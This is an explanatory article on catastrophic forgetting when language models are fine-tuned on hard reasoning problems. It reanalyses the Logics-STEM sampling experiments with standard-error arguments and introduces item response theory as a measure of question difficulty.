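# How Fine-Tuning on Hard Problems Can Erode Basic Reasoning in Language Models, and How Mixed Training Data Can Prevent It

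## What is forgotten, and how it is measured

Fine-tuning means training an existing language model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. To improve a model's reasoning, developers tend to choose hard material, such as competition mathematics, graduate-level science, and worked solutions that run to thousands of words. The model usually gets better at hard problems, but sometimes it also gets worse at easier ones it used to solve, an example of catastrophic forgetting. The usual remedy is to keep some easier or earlier material in the training data.

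*Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports on a model whose score on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong high-school students, rose from 7.7% to 19.4% after fine-tuning. On Minerva, a set of undergraduate science and mathematics questions where it had started out much stronger, its score fell from 37.1% to 31.5%. Its score on MATH-500, a set of school-level competition problems, stayed at 72.85%. These figures are averages over several sampled answers per question, a measure known as avg@k. Whether the model forgot anything depends on the measure, because under pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is right, its Minerva score rose from 55.2% to 58.1% and its AIME score stayed at 36.7%.

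### How fine-tuning works

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and computes a probability for every possible next token. Its weights, the billions of adjustable numbers inside it, determine those probabilities. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers supply questions x together with example answers y, and adjust the weights θ to lower the loss

$$L(\theta) = -\big[\log P_\theta(y_1 \mid x) + \log P_\theta(y_2 \mid x, y_1) + \dots + \log P_\theta(y_n \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{n-1})\big].$$

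Here y_1 to y_n are the tokens of the example answer, and each P is the probability that the model gives to one of them, given the question and the tokens before it. A token with probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and a token with probability 0.001 adds 6.9. SFT therefore penalizes a model heavily for giving low probability to anything in the data, as Wolfe points out in *Continual Learning with RL for LLMs*. The penalty applies to the writer's habits of style as well as to the mathematics.

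Most example answers in this field contain a chain of thought (CoT), the written reasoning that precedes the final answer. A long CoT also includes checking, backtracking and second attempts. People rarely write such text, so developers generate it with a stronger model (the teacher) and train the student model on it, which is called distillation.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model learns from its own output instead of copying the fixed set of texts used in SFT. It attempts each question, a program checks the final answer, and training makes rewarded attempts more likely. The common algorithms compare each attempt's reward with those of the model's other attempts at the same question.

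### Where the idea of catastrophic forgetting comes from

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described catastrophic forgetting in 1989, in a network that learned to add. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) recounts the experiment. The network first mastered the 17 sums that involve a one, from 1+1 to 9+1 and from 1+2 to 1+9. McCloskey and Cohen then trained it only on the 17 sums that involve a two. Its accuracy on the ones fell from 100% to 20% within five trials, to 1% after ten, and to zero by the fifteenth. People who learn a second list of word pairs also forget some of the first, but gradually, which is why the network's forgetting was called catastrophic.

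Language model researchers now use "catastrophic forgetting" more loosely, to mean a marked loss that is rarely total. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) lists examples from earlier work, including falls of about 2 and about 10 points on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test.

French also describes an early study in which Hetherington and Seidenberg retrained networks that seemed to have lost everything, and found that the networks could often relearn the old material very quickly. Later researchers found deeper losses. A score of zero can result from either kind of loss, so the score alone does not show whether a network could quickly relearn the material.

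### Why new training changes old answers

All examples share one set of weights. That sharing allows a network to generalize, and it also allows new training to disturb old answers. A training step moves the weights a short distance in the direction that lowers the loss on the new examples fastest, which is the direction opposite to the gradient of that loss. Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Parameter Learning*, derive what the step does to the loss on old examples:

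$$\Delta L_{\text{old}} \approx -\eta \, \nabla L_{\text{old}} \cdot \nabla L_{\text{new}},$$

where η is the learning rate, the size of the step. If the two gradients point broadly the same way, their product is positive and the old examples improve for free. If they point in opposing directions, the product is negative and the old loss rises.

A toy model has two weights, u and v. It outputs u times the first input plus v times the second, and its loss is half the squared error. The old example has inputs (1, 1) and correct output 2, and the new example has inputs (1, 0) and correct output 0. With u and v both at 0.9, the model outputs 1.8 on the old example and 0.9 on the new one. The gradients are (−0.2, −0.2) for the old example and (0.9, 0) for the new one. Their dot product is −0.18, and the negative sign means they conflict. One gradient step on the new example with learning rate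 η = 0.5 lowers u to 0.45. This halves the error on the new example, but the output on the old example drops to 1.35 and its loss rises from 0.02 to 0.21.

More steps of the same kind bring u to 0 and leave the old output at 0.9, less than half of what it should be. The two tasks are compatible, since the weights u = 0 and v = 2 fit both examples exactly. Training on both examples reaches these weights, but training on the new example alone cannot, because its second input is zero and so no step changes v. The forgetting therefore comes entirely from leaving the old example out of training.

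Yang and colleagues looked for the same conflict in real models. They sorted benchmark questions into those a model answered correctly (old) and those it got wrong (new), then trained it only on the new ones, so the training set contained only questions that were hard for that model. On MMLU, Qwen2.5 7B, an open model from Alibaba, learned 127 new questions and forgot 193 old ones. Among old questions whose gradients conflicted with those of the new ones, the model forgot 36.0% of the third with the strongest conflict and 0.9% of the third with the weakest. The gap was much smaller for Llama 3.2 3B on medical questions, where the figures were 12.6% and 11.1%.

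The formula describes one small step, but a training run takes thousands. Even in the toy case, it predicts that the old loss will rise by 0.09, when the actual rise is 0.19. Su and Zhang (2026), in *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, tested a local model of this type on 64 protected facts. It predicted the effect of small weight changes almost perfectly, with correlations of 0.974 to 0.998, but five preregistered predictions about forgetting that they based on it failed. In the smallest language model they tested, forgetting a single fact took a weight change about 18 times larger than any on which they had checked the local model. Conflicting gradients explain how forgetting can begin, but they don't reliably predict how much a model will forget over a whole run.

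### Which questions count as easy

Six benchmarks appear often in this research. The scores below are for Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, as listed in *Logics-STEM* (Xu, Fang and colleagues, 2026). *Logics-STEM* used GSM8K as a source of training questions but did not test on it.

| Benchmark | Content | Questions | Value of one question | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Grade-school word problems | 1,319 | 0.08 points | – |
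| MATH500 | School-level competition problems | 500 | 0.2 points | 97.4% |
| MMLU-Pro | Multiple choice in 14 subjects, up to ten options | about 12,000 | 0.008 points | 83.0% (seven mostly scientific subjects) |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level biology, physics and chemistry, four options | 198 | 0.5 points | 62.0% |
| AIME 2025 | Competition problems with whole-number answers from 0 to 999 | 30 | 3.3 points | 67.3% |
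| HMMT February 2025 | Problems from the Harvard–MIT tournament | 30 | 3.3 points | 44.2% |

The order is only roughly one of difficulty, since Qwen3-8B does better on AIME than on GPQA-Diamond, and it can fail completely for other models. In *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Mathematical Reasoning Finetuning through Mixed Training* (Reynolds, 2025), Flan-T5-Base, a model with 250 million weights, solved 3.1% of linear equations in one unknown before fine-tuning and 12.0% after training on nearly 400,000 such equations. School algebra is a hard benchmark for that model. Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, describe how their evaluation platform, MathArena, replaced its competition benchmarks with questions from new research papers because the competitions had become too easy for models. By autumn 2026, the best model scored 80.6% on the new questions. An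 elementary benchmark is therefore best defined as one that the starting model already mostly passes, which for Qwen3-8B includes MATH500 but not AIME.

MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond should be considered separately because they test broad knowledge more than basic skill. A model can miss a question about an enzyme because it no longer retrieves a fact or no longer ends its answer with an option letter, even if its arithmetic is as good as before. Lower scores on GSM8K or MATH500 are much better evidence that basic reasoning has suffered.

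### Hard-only training as an extreme mixture

Suppose that someone sorts a pool of training questions into groups by difficulty. Difficulty itself is not observable, so researchers use a proxy such as the length of the answer, the school level or the share of models that solve the question (item response theory turns such records into a difficulty score). A training set is then a data mixture:

$$p(x) = \sum_k w_k \, p_k(x), \qquad w_k \ge 0, \quad \sum_k w_k = 1.$$

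Here p_k is the distribution of questions within group k, and w_k is that group's share of the training set. Each problem in MATH, the larger dataset from which MATH500 is drawn, has one of five difficulty levels. An even mixture gives each level a weight of 0.2, while training only on the hardest level gives the weights (0, 0, 0, 0, 1).

The average gradient is the same weighted sum of the groups' gradients. A group with weight zero therefore has no influence on any training step, like the old example in the toy model. The model will still improve on that group if its gradient points the same way as that of the hard problems, but if the gradients conflict, nothing in the training corrects the drift. Xu and colleagues note in statistical terms that training offers no guarantee for kinds of question absent from the data. Stratified sampling sets the weights deliberately instead of accepting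 whatever the pool or a filter produces. Replay adds a group made of earlier training data or of the model's earlier successful answers.

### What to compare with what

Measuring forgetting requires the starting model's score. If one training recipe scores below another on MATH500, both may still have improved on the starting model. Reynolds reports this baseline. Flan-T5-Base judged whether one sentence follows from another with 81.0% accuracy before fine-tuning and 16.5% after training on equations alone. Guessing among the three possible labels would give about 33%, so the fine-tuned model had probably often stopped producing a valid label, losing the answer format at least as much as its understanding of the task.

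A drop from the starting model's score does not show that the difficulty of the training problems caused it. Any fine-tuning changes a model's style and weights, and a random sample from the same pool might have done equal damage. Testing this requires a control run on a random sample of equal size. *Limits of Difficulty Scaling* (2026) used such a control to study the reverse case, training on easier problems. It found that a small model trained by reinforcement learning on the three easier levels of MATH beat one trained on all five, even on level 4 problems (29.0% against 24.9%). To separate the effect of question choice from that of a smaller training set, the experiment included a run on a random subsample of the same size. With SFT, equal size could mean the same number of examples or the same number of tokens. Hard questions come with longer answers, so a thousand hard examples can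 contain several times as many tokens as a thousand random ones.

The last run needed trains on a mixture of hard and easier data, to show whether the easier data prevents the loss and how it affects performance on hard problems. When Reynolds combined equations and sentence pairs in equal parts, accuracy on the sentence pairs ended at 86.2%, and accuracy on the equations matched that of the equations-only run. The easier data can replace some of the hard data or be added to it. Replacing it keeps the amount of training fixed and changes only the mix, while adding to it, as Reynolds did, also lengthens the training.

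An average score can hide forgetting, because it stays the same if a model starts getting 20 questions wrong and 20 others right. Harmon and colleagues therefore count the questions that go from right to wrong separately from those that go from wrong to right, and subtract the changes that lucky guesses would produce. If a model scores 62% on a four-option test both before and after training, then by their formula, guessing accounts for right-to-wrong changes on nearly 5% of the questions, or about ten questions on GPQA-Diamond. Across almost 30 pairs of models before and after training, they found mostly low to moderate forgetting, far less than the literature had led them to expect.

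### When a difference is too small to mean anything

The first check on a score difference is to convert it into a number of questions. A three-point difference is 15 questions on MATH500 and about one on AIME.

A rough standard error comes next. For a score p on n questions, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives

$$SE = \sqrt{p(1-p)/n}, \qquad SE_{A-B} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2}$$

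for one model and for the difference between two. Luck in the choice of questions can easily produce a difference of less than about two standard errors. Near the scores of Qwen3-8B, the standard error of a difference is about 1 point on MATH500, 5 on GPQA-Diamond and 12 on AIME.

Better measurement reduces these figures. Sampling several answers per question removes some of the noise. In an example from Miller, 16 answers per question would cut the standard error by almost 40%. Comparing two models question by question also helps, because they tend to fail on the same questions. If their scores have a correlation of 0.5, this halves the variance of the difference. Together, these methods would reduce the AIME figure to about 5 points, so even a careful study needs a gap of around 10 points to tell a real difference from noise. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) pooled 59 problems from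 two years of AIME, sampled four answers to each, and treated the results as descriptive because the uncertainty was 13 to 16 points either way.

The opening example now looks less impressive. The 11.7-point gain on AIME is three and a half questions, with a standard error of roughly 9 points. The 5.6-point fall on Minerva is 15 of 272 questions, with a standard error of about 4 points. Neither change reaches two standard errors on this cautious estimate, which ignores the repeated answers and the overlap in questions.

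Testing three training runs on six benchmarks produces 18 pairwise differences, and at the usual 5% threshold about one will look significant by chance. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six models on 1,497 MMLU-Pro questions and found that claims about their ranking held up only when the analysis corrected for multiple comparisons and compared the models question by question.

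All these formulas cover chance variation in the questions and the sampled answers. Only repeated training runs can measure the variation between runs, and Reynolds trained each version once. That hardly matters for a fall of 64.5 points on 9,815 questions, where the standard error is about half a point, but it is a serious limitation for the gaps of two or three points that are common in this field.

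## Choosing training questions by answer length: the Logics-STEM experiment

Public collections hold millions of questions, far more than developers of reasoning datasets can afford to use. Developers have to pay for a teacher model to write a worked answer to each question, and then for the student model to train on it. They want to spend that money on questions hard enough to teach the student something, so they need a cheap way to find them.

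The most direct measure of difficulty is the share of attempts that a model gets right, but estimating it takes many attempts per question. Measuring answer length takes only one answer, and many public datasets already include one. *InfiAlign* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compared answer lengths across four levels of difficulty and found that harder problems had longer answers in both mathematics and programming. The link is loose, especially in mathematics, where lengths vary widely within a level, but a developer sorting ten million questions can tolerate many errors. Long answers also give the student model more reasoning to copy.

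### Long answers against a random sample

*Open Thoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025), from a largely academic project that publishes training data for reasoning models, compared several ways of choosing questions. For each method, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older and weaker relative of Qwen3-8B, on 31,600 examples and tested the resulting model on eight benchmarks in mathematics, code and science. In one method, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rated the difficulty of each question and the researchers kept the hardest. In another, a model answered each question directly and they kept the questions with the longest answers. Choosing by answer length worked best for mathematics and science questions, and rated difficulty worked best for code. The best method beat random selection by an average of 4% for mathematics questions and 6% for code.

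Guha and colleagues chose GPT-4.1-mini to generate the answers whose length they measured, and they used length only to pick questions. The students in these tests trained on answers from a different model, DeepSeek-R1. Many developers save money by ranking questions by the length of the training answers themselves instead of generating a separate set. But the student then also trains on longer answers, so any effect could come from the questions or from the answers.

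Cai and colleagues ranked questions by answer length. They drew 17,100 examples from a public collection of 1.4 million, either at random or by taking those with the longest answers, and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Base on each set. A third set also favored long answers but drew them from across subjects and clusters of similar questions. They repeated the comparison with 10,000 examples from a collection of science questions.

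| Questions drawn from | Selection | MATH500 | GPQA-Diamond | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General collection | Random | 75.60 | 33.21 | 50.31 |
| General collection | Longest answers | 83.30 | 35.81 | 56.88 |
| General collection | Long answers, spread over topics | 82.21 | 37.82 | 55.13 |
| Science collection | Random | 72.00 | 40.23 | 53.10 |
| Science collection | Longest answers | 65.90 | 38.51 | 57.35 |
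| Science collection | Long answers, spread over topics | 69.95 | 41.28 | 56.94 |

On the general collection, choosing the longest answers raised the MATH500 score by 7.7 points over random selection, which is 38 or 39 questions, or about three standard errors. The 6.6-point gain on MMLU-Pro is even less likely to be due to chance, because that benchmark has about 12,000 questions. On the science collection, the same method lowered the MATH500 score by 6.1 points, or about two standard errors, but raised the MMLU-Pro score by 4.3 points. The differences on GPQA-Diamond, which has only 198 questions, are too small to interpret for either collection.

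Selecting for length can therefore hurt scores on an easier mathematics test, at least when the training questions are about something else. Spreading the selection across topics recovered about two thirds of that loss. Selecting for length helped when the training questions were all mathematical. Cai and colleagues compared students trained on 10,000 long-answer or 10,000 short-answer questions from the same mathematics collection. The student trained on the long-answer set scored higher on every test, including MATH500 (76.45% against 73.25%).

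None of these results measures forgetting, because the ablation tables leave out Qwen2.5-7B-Base's score before training. A student that scored 65.9% on MATH500 may have got worse or merely improved less than the others. These students also had much less ability to lose than Qwen3-8B has. Even the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved only about 76% of MATH500 in Cai and colleagues' tests. Because each training set had the same number of examples, the long-answer sets contained more tokens, so part of the 7.7 points may come from the extra training text.

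Another of their comparisons used two sets of answers to the same well-known 1,000 hard questions, one written by DeepSeek-R1 and the other by QwQ-32B, an Alibaba model. QwQ-32B's answers were 20% longer on average and contained 78% more phrases such as "let me double-check". Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scored 7.3 points higher on AIME 2024 after training on QwQ-32B's answers than after training on DeepSeek-R1's. Cai and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent across all benchmarks, but on MATH500 the score fell from 95.40% to 94.35%. That difference is about five questions out of 500, which is within the noise, and the two teacher models' answers differ in more than length. Still, a gain on competition problems with a slight loss on an easier test is the pattern that the Logics-STEM developers set out to correct.

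### The Logics-STEM sampling rule

Logics-STEM is a family of reasoning models that Alibaba published in January 2026 along with most of the training data. Xu and colleagues collected questions from more than twenty public datasets, some with questions a model had written from books and web pages. A large Alibaba model labeled each question by subject, school level and answer type. The team then discarded incomplete or unsolvable questions and removed duplicates, which left about 10 million.

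The teacher was Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507, an open Alibaba model with 235 billion weights, almost thirty times as many as the student had. It wrote a long chain of thought for each question, within a limit of 32,768 tokens. When its final answer disagreed with a known correct one, it answered once more. Xu and colleagues kept the second answer even if it was wrong, because removing wrong answers had made the student worse. Guha and colleagues had also tried several ways of filtering out bad answers, but none clearly helped. The longest answers in the Logics-STEM data therefore probably include many to questions that the teacher failed to solve.

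This process produced 7.2 million examples, too many to train on comfortably. Xu and colleagues first considered keeping only the questions with the longest answers, but they report that this hurt the student on "relatively elementary benchmarks". They instead used stratified sampling, with answer length as a proxy for difficulty. They kept every example above the 75th percentile of answer length, "downsampled by 50%" those between the 50th and 75th percentiles, and "downsampled by 10%" those between the 20th and 50th. They do not mention the shortest fifth, which they presumably dropped.

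The phrase "downsampled by 10%" could mean keeping 10% of the examples or removing 10% of them. If they kept 10%, the fraction of the pool that survives is

$$0.25 \times 1 + 0.25 \times 0.5 + 0.30 \times 0.1 = 0.405,$$

or 2.9 million examples out of 7.2 million. If they removed 10%, the last term becomes 0.30 × 0.9 and the fraction rises to 0.645, or 4.6 million examples. Dividing each term by the total gives the data mixture that the student trains on.

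| Answer length | Share of the pool | Share of the training set if 10% stay | Share of the training set if 10% go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest fifth | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 20th to 50th percentile | 30% | 7.4% | 41.9% |
| 50th to 75th percentile | 25% | 30.9% | 19.4% |
| Longest quarter | 25% | 61.7% | 38.8% |

Keeping 10% is a much more plausible reading than removing 10%. Removing 10% would mean sampling 90% of fairly short answers and 50% of longer ones, which makes no sense in a rule meant to favor long answers.

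Neither reading matches the reported result. The final training set has 2.2 million examples, about 30% of the pool, with 1.05 million in mathematics and 1.14 million in other sciences and engineering. The ambiguous phrase can't explain the mismatch, because the longest quarter and half of the next quarter already total 2.7 million. Xu and colleagues must also have cut the data in some other way. They describe the rule as applying to "STEM-related data", but their subject labels include business and the humanities. If they first dropped a quarter of the 7.2 million examples as outside the rule, keeping 10% would leave 2.19 million, which matches the reported total. The public version of the dataset shrank by nearly the same ratio, from 5.3 million to 1.6 million. This explanation is a guess, but it fits both pairs of numbers. Under the other reading, they would have had to drop more than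 half of the pool first.

Assuming that 10% stay, the "stratified" mixture still favors long answers. About 62% of the examples come from the longest quarter, and their share of the tokens is even higher. Suppose answers in the three surviving groups average 3,000, 5,000 and 12,000 tokens, from shortest to longest (invented figures, since Xu and colleagues do not report the real ones). The longest quarter would then supply about 81% of all training tokens, and the group between the 20th and 50th percentiles about 2%. Because the loss in SFT is a sum over tokens, the gradient would be weighted almost as heavily toward the longest answers.

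Xu and colleagues' own theory shows what such a mixture risks. They write the loss that a developer would like to minimize as an average over the training data, with each example weighted by a density ratio. For a mixture of length groups, their formula reduces to

$$L_{\text{target}}(\theta) = \sum_k w_k \, r_k \, L_k(\theta), \qquad r_k = v_k / w_k.$$

Here w_k is again group k's share of the training set, v_k is its share of the questions on which the model should do well, and L_k is the average loss on its examples. Ordinary training leaves out the ratio r_k, so it gives too little weight to groups with a large ratio. If a developer wants the model to do well on the whole pool in its original proportions, the ratio for the longest quarter, which is overrepresented, is 0.25/0.617, or about 0.4. For examples between the 20th and 50th percentiles, it is 0.30/0.074, or about 4. The training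 set contains no examples from the shortest fifth, so the ratio for that group has no finite value and the formula no longer holds.

Xu and colleagues use answer length as a proxy for difficulty, so the questions with the shortest answers count as the easiest. A method meant to protect elementary reasoning therefore leaves out the easiest fifth of the data. If it protects that ability anyway, the protection must come from questions with medium-length answers whose gradients happen to align with those of the easiest questions.

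### The sampling ablation

To compare sampling methods, Xu and colleagues drew 200,000 examples with each method and trained a student on them for one pass through the data (one epoch). They describe a trade-off in which choosing by length alone brought "notable gains" on competition problems but "significant performance drops" on MATH500, GPQA-Diamond and the mathematics part of MMLU-Pro. The scores below are averages over 16 answers per question for AIME, HMMT and GPQA-Diamond, and over four for MATH500. Scores for MMLU-Pro-STEM, which combines seven subjects from MMLU-Pro, are based on one answer per question.

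| Benchmark | Longest answers only | Stratified by length | Difference | Difference in questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 55.62 | 53.12 | −2.50 | 0.75 |
| HMMT February 2025 | 36.88 | 34.38 | −2.50 | 0.75 |
| MATH500 | 95.35 | 95.50 | +0.15 | 0.75 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 46.88 | 49.91 | +3.03 | 6 |
| MMLU-Pro-STEM | 75.81 | 79.15 | +3.34 | about 220 |

On each of the first three benchmarks, the two methods differ by three quarters of one question. On MATH500, that is 3 answers out of 2,000. The standard error of that difference is about 1.3 points, nearly nine times the difference, so the experiment gives no evidence that choosing questions by answer length alone damages elementary mathematics. It also gives no good evidence of gains on competition problems. The paper's text reports a gain on AIME 2024 and a loss on the mathematics part of MMLU-Pro, but the results table omits both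 scores, which might have strengthened the case.

The difference on GPQA-Diamond is harder to judge. The gap of about 3 points, or six questions, is well under one standard error on the cautious estimate. Sixteen answers per question and a question-by-question comparison might reduce the standard error to around 2 points, but the gap would still be only about one and a half times that. Cai and colleagues drew three random sets of 1,000 examples from the same pool and trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on each. The three models scored 64.52%, 66.60% and 64.65% on GPQA-Diamond, a spread of 2.1 points due to chance in sampling and training. Results should vary less between draws with a larger training set, but a gap of 3 points between two single runs is not far outside that range.

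MMLU-Pro-STEM is the exception. It has roughly 6,700 questions, so the standard error of the difference is about 0.7 points, and the 3.3-point gap is more than four standard errors. Xu and colleagues report one run per method. Variation between runs could explain part of the gap, but it would have to be unusually large to explain all of it. Stratified sampling probably preserved something that choosing by length alone did not, and this helped on a broad multiple-choice science test but not on school-level competition problems.

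Xu and colleagues also tried stratifying by school level instead of length, using labels the large Alibaba model had assigned, which run from elementary school through secondary school and university to competition level. The model trained on this set scored 52.29% on AIME 2025, 34.58% on HMMT, 94.2% on MATH500 and 48.42% on GPQA-Diamond. They conclude that answer length is the better proxy for difficulty, but these results don't favor either proxy. The scores from the two stratified sets differ by at most a quarter of a question on each competition, three questions on GPQA-Diamond and seven on MATH500, where the gap of 1.3 points is about one standard error.

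The school-level result counts a little against the broader idea that any mixture of difficulties protects elementary skills. On MATH500, the student trained on the school-level mixture scored slightly below the one trained only on the longest answers, though the difference could be chance. But anyone who treats the GPQA-Diamond gap as proof that stratifying works would also have to treat this gap as proof that stratifying by school level does harm.

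The contrast between the two training sets was also mild. In a stratified set of 200,000 examples, about 123,000 would come from the longest quarter if the rule keeps 10% of the shorter group. Xu and colleagues do not say where they set the cutoff for the set chosen by length alone. If that set came entirely from the longest quarter, the two sets differed in only about 77,000 examples, of which only about 15,000 had answers shorter than the median. Including a substantial share of easy questions in one set might have produced larger differences on MATH500 in either direction.

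### What the student could do before training

To tell whether these students forgot anything, we have to compare them with the model they started from. The ablation table's caption describes the results as "based on Qwen3-8B", which is the name of the finished model that Alibaba had already trained to reason at length. Xu and colleagues write "Qwen3-8B-Base" when they mean the version without this later training. The right baseline is therefore Qwen3-8B's own scores, which appear below beside those of a student trained on the full set of 2.2 million examples.

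| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B before training | 200,000 longest answers | 200,000 stratified by length | Full 2.2 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 67.3 | 55.62 | 53.12 | 73.33 |
| HMMT February 2025 | 44.17 | 36.88 | 34.38 | 57.71 |
| MATH500 | 97.4 | 95.35 | 95.50 | 97.50 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 62.0 | 46.88 | 49.91 | 72.70 |
| MMLU-Pro-STEM | 83.02 | 75.81 | 79.15 | 85.20 |

Both students trained on 200,000 examples scored below the starting model, Qwen3-8B, on all five benchmarks. The student trained on the set stratified by school level also scored below it on every benchmark except MMLU-Pro-STEM, for which there is no figure to compare. The "notable gains" on AIME and HMMT are gains only over the other students. Training on questions chosen by length alone lowered scores by about 12 points on AIME 2025 and 7 on HMMT relative to Qwen3-8B. These results don't fit the account in which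 a model gets better at hard problems while getting worse at easy ones, because scores fell far more on the hard problems than on MATH500.

The table also shows that stratified sampling reduced forgetting on three tests but made the loss slightly worse on the two competitions. On MATH500, the only test of elementary mathematics, the score fell by 2.05 points with length alone and by 1.90 with stratified sampling, so stratifying avoided only about 7% of the loss. It avoided 20% of the loss on GPQA-Diamond and 46% on MMLU-Pro-STEM, a broad test.

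Even the loss on MATH500 is uncertain. Qwen3-8B's developers reported a score of 97.4%, but the model scored 96.3% when Xu and colleagues ran it with twice the usual limit on answer length. The student trained on the longest answers scored less than 1 point below that, a difference of about five questions. The losses on the two science tests are much too large to be explained by a similar difference in the baseline score.

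All of this depends on the caption being right. Xu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B-Base on the full 2.2 million examples, and it finished within a point of the student that had started from Qwen3-8B on AIME 2025, HMMT, MATH500 and GPQA-Diamond. A student's final scores are therefore weak evidence of which model it started from. If the ablation actually started from the base version, the students may have improved on every benchmark, in which case the experiment would show no forgetting. The gap between the two sampling methods on MMLU-Pro-STEM would remain, but it would reflect only how much each student had learned.

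### Why scores fell in the short runs

If the ablation did start from Qwen3-8B, training on text from a much stronger teacher made it worse. The difficulty of the questions is one possible cause, but the experiment has no control run on 200,000 random examples to isolate that effect. Imitating another model may be another cause. Alibaba had already carefully tuned the way Qwen3-8B reasons, and training on another model's text disturbs that, whatever the text is about.

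The small size of the ablation runs supports this suspicion. In the main run, the student went through the full set of 2.2 million examples three times, so it saw 33 times as much data as the students in the ablation. Xu and colleagues list a batch of 128 examples per step for the main run and a warm-up of 1,000 steps, during which the learning rate climbs to its full value. If they kept these settings for the ablation, training lasted about 1,560 steps and the warm-up took up nearly two thirds of them, compared with 2% of the roughly 52,000 steps in the main run. A student stopped so early may have lost some of its old habits before properly learning the new ones.

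The limit on answer length may explain some of the drop on competition problems. Evaluation normally allowed 32,768 tokens, and an answer that reaches the limit without a result counts as wrong. Doubling the limit raised the AIME 2025 score of the student trained on the full set from 73.33% to 85.62%, but raised Qwen3-8B's score by only about 2 points. Students of this teacher evidently write longer answers and so reach the limit more often. The limit probably also lowered the AIME and HMMT scores in the ablation. It is a less likely cause of the losses on the science tests, because doubling it changed the full-set student's scores on GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro-STEM by less than half a point.

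The two sampling methods may have scored differently on MMLU-Pro-STEM because they selected different mixes of subjects. This is at least as likely as a loss of elementary reasoning, which the MATH500 scores don't support. Competition mathematics tends to draw very long answers, while a question about cell biology can take a few paragraphs, so choosing by length alone probably selected mostly mathematics questions. Stratifying by length would have brought back some of the other sciences as a side effect. Xu and colleagues don't report the subjects in each ablation set, but the science results in *InfiAlign* suggest that subject matters. Selecting for length there also changed the scores on mathematics and broad knowledge in opposite directions.

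The question format could also matter. GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro are multiple-choice, while a training set rich in competition problems contains mostly questions with numerical answers. A student trained on such a set may stop answering with an option letter, which is how Xu and colleagues explain the poor scores of another model, Klear-Reasoner-8B, on these tests. Counting the students' answers that lack a valid letter could show whether this happened in the ablation, but they don't report that count.

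If either explanation is right, stratified sampling helps for reasons that have little to do with difficulty. A developer could then get the same benefit more directly by fixing the share of each subject and answer format while still choosing the longest answers within each group. Cai and colleagues did something similar by spreading their selection over topics. On the general collection, their student kept nearly all of the gain on MATH500 and most of the gain on MMLU-Pro. They did not compare this method with stratifying by length, so it is unclear which protects a student better.

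However, adding variety can lower scores. Guha and colleagues built sets of 31,600 code questions from different numbers of sources. Training on questions from the two best sources gave an average score of 41.3% across all eight benchmarks, compared with 36.4% for sixteen sources. Scores fell in mathematics and science too, although every set contained only code questions. The lower-ranked sources added more kinds of question but also worse ones. A mixture with sensible proportions can therefore still fail if the added questions are poor.

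### Training on the full set

The student trained on the full 2.2 million examples shows almost no loss on the five benchmarks. It scores 0.1 points higher than Qwen3-8B on MATH500, almost 11 points higher on GPQA-Diamond, and about 2 points higher on MMLU-Pro-STEM. Its only decline at the usual answer limit is 0.6 points on the science subjects of CMMLU, a Chinese multiple-choice test, and this becomes a gain when the limit doubles. Xu and colleagues got similar results with the larger Qwen3-32B, which improved from 96.55% to 98.30% on MATH500 and from 68.18% to 76.64% on GPQA-Diamond.

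According to the sampling rule Xu and colleagues describe, this training set consisted mostly of questions with very long answers and contained none from the shortest fifth. A model can therefore train heavily on hard material and still keep a score of over 97% on school-level mathematics. The model may have kept that score because of the minority of medium-length answers, the strong teacher or the amount of training. Separating these explanations would require a second run of the same size on the longest answers alone, which Xu and colleagues did not do. They did mix earlier data back in when they trained the finished student further on new, harder questions, and those runs test replay much more directly than the sampling ablation does.

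## Training on one difficulty level at a time

The two Logics-STEM training sets probably shared most of their questions, so comparing them reveals little about the effect of difficulty. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner test in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*. They sorted benchmark questions by difficulty, trained a model on one narrow band at a time, and measured how its accuracy changed on every other band. If training on hard questions preserves easier skills, a model trained only on the hardest band should do at least as well on the easiest band as it did before training.

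### Difficulty scores from thousands of models

Kordi and colleagues measured difficulty with item response theory, which test designers use to estimate the ability of students and the difficulty of questions together. Here the students are language models. The simplest version, called the Rasch or one-parameter model, gives each language model j an ability θ_j and each question i a difficulty β_i:

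$$P(\text{model } j \text{ answers question } i \text{ correctly}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_j - \beta_i)}}.$$

A model's chance of answering a question correctly depends only on the gap between the model's ability and the question's difficulty. A model with ability 1 has a 73% chance at difficulty 0 and a 27% chance at difficulty 2. For a weaker model with ability −1, the chances are 27% and 5%. In practice, the abilities and difficulties are unknown, so a program estimates them by finding the values that best fit a table of right and wrong answers. If 27% of attempts at a question succeed, its difficulty is 2 if the models that tried it have ability 1, but 0 if they have ability −1.

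That correction matters when different models attempt different questions. Kordi and colleagues took their records from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public site with test results for thousands of models, where essentially the same models attempted every question in a dataset. In that case, the Rasch model puts questions in the same order as ranking them by the share of models that solved them. The method is strong here more because it uses many models, at least 4,354 per dataset, than because of the formula.

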